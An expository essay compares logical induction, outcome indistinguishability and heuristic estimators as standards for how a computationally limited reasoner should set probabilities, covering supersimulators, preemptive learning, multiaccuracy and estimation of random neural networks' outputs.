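Computing a logical inductor's prices takes more time than any polynomial-time trader has. In outcome indistinguishability without oracle access, a forecaster only slightly larger than the distinguishers is enough. The literature contains at least three arguments that the forecaster must always be somewhat larger.

Dwork and Tankala found a way around those arguments. They prove that every function g from n-bit strings to {0, 1}, however hard to compute, has a forecaster of some size s that resists every distinguisher of size up to s^100, with a margin of 1/10. The size s may depend on g but never exceeds a fixed power of n. They call such a forecaster a supersimulator and note that the result was already implicit in Dwork and colleagues' construction for code access.

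We can see why from the learning algorithm. It starts with a small forecaster and searches for a distinguisher, of size up to the 100th power of the forecaster's, that has an advantage above 1/10. If it finds one, it uses it to correct the forecaster, and otherwise it stops. Each correction makes the forecaster much larger, so the next search has to cover much larger distinguishers. But because each distinguisher it uses has an advantage above 1/10, there can be at most 33 corrections, so the algorithm must end with a forecaster that resists distinguishers far larger than itself.

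The arguments for a gap fix the size of the distinguishers in advance, whereas Dwork and Tankala let it depend on g. Their result has little practical use on its own, because their illustrative limit on distinguisher size is n^(10^300).

A market cannot fool every distinguisher slightly larger than itself if its language describes the market's own program. Suppose a forecaster h has size s, and let g(x) be 1 exactly when h(x) is below one half. A distinguisher slightly larger than s can compute g(x) from h(x) and accept an outcome only if it equals g(x). It accepts every real outcome and, on average, at most half of the artificial ones. The supersimulator theorem still holds for this g, but it supplies a different forecaster, such as one that computes g exactly. The theorem requires g to be fixed before the forecaster is chosen, so it does not cover a sentence about that forecaster's own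 output.

This also explains how both standards can let testers see the code of what they are testing. Some efficient traders contain a copy of the market's program, so keeping the program secret would not protect a logical inductor. The inductor is safe because traders don't have time to run the program for the current day. Distinguishers with code access can run the predictor, since their time limit grows with the length of its code. The predictor withstands them by being very large, and the outcomes stay the same as it grows.

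### Logical induction as a standard for an embedded reasoner

An embedded reasoner faces some questions about its own later forecasts and some that may never be answered, and its questions are not drawn at random from a fixed population. Logical induction applies a single condition to all of them without requiring the reasoner to know which patterns to look for or how long the answers will take.

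Logical induction also constrains how prices change over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in their preemptive learning theorem. Suppose an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences, and the price of each will reach at least 60 cents on some later day. Then from some point on, the price of the nth sentence is already close to 60 cents or higher on day n. A logical inductor therefore does not keep making the same mistake of raising its prices too late. Outcome indistinguishability judges one forecast per case and doesn't address how forecasts should change over time.

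A logical inductor can also learn from observation. Conditioning its prices on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider bits that the axioms leave open, such as the readings of a sensor. In the limit, the inductor's price for any finite string of such bits is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to it.

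One objection is that a real reasoner runs for only a finite time, so the prices it sets cannot violate the logical induction criterion.

One reply is that the algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires, particularly with a short list of traders. Suppose the firm contains 1,000 traders, each with a budget of 1 dollar and a weight of 1/1,000. Together they can lose the firm at most 1 dollar, and MarketMaker keeps the firm's value below 1 dollar. So no trader can ever gain more than 2,000 dollars. Now suppose one of the traders stakes 5% of its wealth on each claim in some group, and the answers arrive promptly. By the capital argument for defensive forecasting, the bias on that group is at most

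ln(2,000) / (0.05 × 3,000) + 0.05

or about 0.10, after 3,000 claims.

An auditor can check this guarantee, but it applies only to the 1,000 chosen traders and no longer covers every efficient pattern. It is close to online outcome indistinguishability, with the important addition that traders can also profit from contradictions between unsettled claims.

### Outcome indistinguishability as a standard for an embedded reasoner

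A reasoner with limited computing power can't pass every test, so it is useful to know which tests it does pass. Outcome indistinguishability specifies the class of tests and the margin, and one can calculate how much data and computing time are enough, however hard the true answers are to compute.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest that when a richer description of the cases becomes available, a predictor can improve its current forecasts by continuing with new distinguishers that use the added information. For example, about 61% of large whole numbers are squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides them. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a number should say 61%. If the forecaster then learns whether 4 divides the number, the forecast should change to 0% if it does and 81% if it doesn't.

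In this example, the potential falls from about 0.24 to about 0.12. The learning algorithm's limit on corrections still applies to the whole process, no matter how many times the description changes.

Learning requires examples with answers, and the answers a limited reasoner already has are mostly the easy ones. Someone who has computed the first trillion digits of pi can train a predictor on random positions among them, but the resulting guarantee covers only the first trillion positions, not position 10^100. A logical inductor also relies on answers, but they only have to arrive eventually, and it has to assign probabilities to hard claims long before they do.

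The online version does not need a fixed population. This is a good reply for questions about traffic or bank failures, where the answers come soon. It is less convincing for mathematics, because even the extensions that allow delayed answers require the number of unanswered questions to be small compared with the number asked.

Dwork and colleagues raise a different concern, that a predictor can be wrong in a way no efficient inspection can detect. This may not matter to a reasoner with fixed abilities, since it could never notice the error. But a reasoner whose computing power grows may later be able to run a test that its old forecasts fail, and would then have to enlarge the class of distinguishers and learn again. A logical inductor does this automatically, because more traders join each day.

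### Errors that an estimator could not have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging forecasts by whether the forecaster could have predicted its own errors. It studies heuristic estimators, which are hypothetical algorithms that take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess at the expression's value. Like a proof checker, an estimator does not look for arguments itself, but it also accepts arguments that fall short of proof.

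One example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments beyond the fact that there are 20 digits, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise it to 90.5, and a proof that the next is 4 should bring it back to 90. After proofs for all 20 digits, the estimate should be the exact sum, 78.

Christiano and colleagues draw two conditions from the principle that errors should be unpredictable:

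- Iterated estimation: the estimator's best guess about what it will estimate after considering more arguments should be its current estimate. Before it sees any proof, its estimate of its next estimate should be 90. Logical inductors have a similar property in the theorem on no expected net update.
- Error orthogonality: the error should have no correlation, by the estimator's own lights, with any estimate that it could make from the arguments it has considered. If an estimator had seen the proof that the first digit is 5 and still reported 90, it could predict that its estimate was too low by 0.5.

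Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which is a weakness. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about itself and returning its current estimate, without reasoning well about anything else. The conditions are also hard to use in a search for a good estimator, because checking them requires the estimator's code.

They therefore try a version based on averages over a known collection of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of

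(Y − f(Y))·X

is 0, where Y is the true value. If Y is the outcome of a claim, f(Y) its forecast and X the number of shares A(1) − A(0), this average is a trader's profit and a distinguisher's advantage. Christiano and colleagues take the term for accuracy with respect to several quantities, multiaccuracy, from the research on fairness that also underlies outcome indistinguishability.

They prove that f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its average squared error. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b has the right average, and its error, 2a, has no correlation with the estimate. But the average of its error times a is 2, so it is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a makes it exact.

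This version works less well on harder problems. For the expected product of several correlated, normally distributed numbers, they show that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their other example is the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. An estimator fitted to three simple predictors is accurate with respect to all three, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural estimator based on the same predictors avoids this but is not accurate. They conclude that the approach based on averages is unlikely to succeed.

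The negative estimates also show a weakness of outcome indistinguishability. Even when errors average out against every chosen test, an estimate can be clearly impossible in a particular case. A logical inductor would eventually assign a price near 0 to the claim that a matrix with positive entries has a negative permanent, because a trader who can recognise such matrices could sell that claim.

Christiano and colleagues describe a logical inductor as reasoning inductively, because it gives more weight to methods that have done well so far, whereas the heuristic estimator they seek should reason deductively from the arguments it is given. They also compare their aim with Boaz Barak's work on estimates that look reasonable to a large class of observers, which is similar to outcome indistinguishability. A heuristic estimator has to satisfy only the observers it receives, in the form of arguments.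 Christiano and colleagues suggest that this narrower goal may allow a much broader range of possible observers.

A heuristic estimator is attractive for a reasoner with little time because its estimates would depend on reasons that someone could inspect and would not need a long record of past questions. But no general heuristic estimator exists yet, and it is unclear whether any algorithm meaningfully satisfies all the conditions.

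Later work has made progress on a special case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and many units in each layer. The paper gives a method for estimating such a network's average loss without samples, and shows in theory and in experiments that it is substantially more efficient than running the network on many random inputs. The result covers networks before training. The paper also cites a broader 2025 conjecture by Eric Neyman and colleagues that a method which works from a system's structure can match or beat any other estimation procedure.
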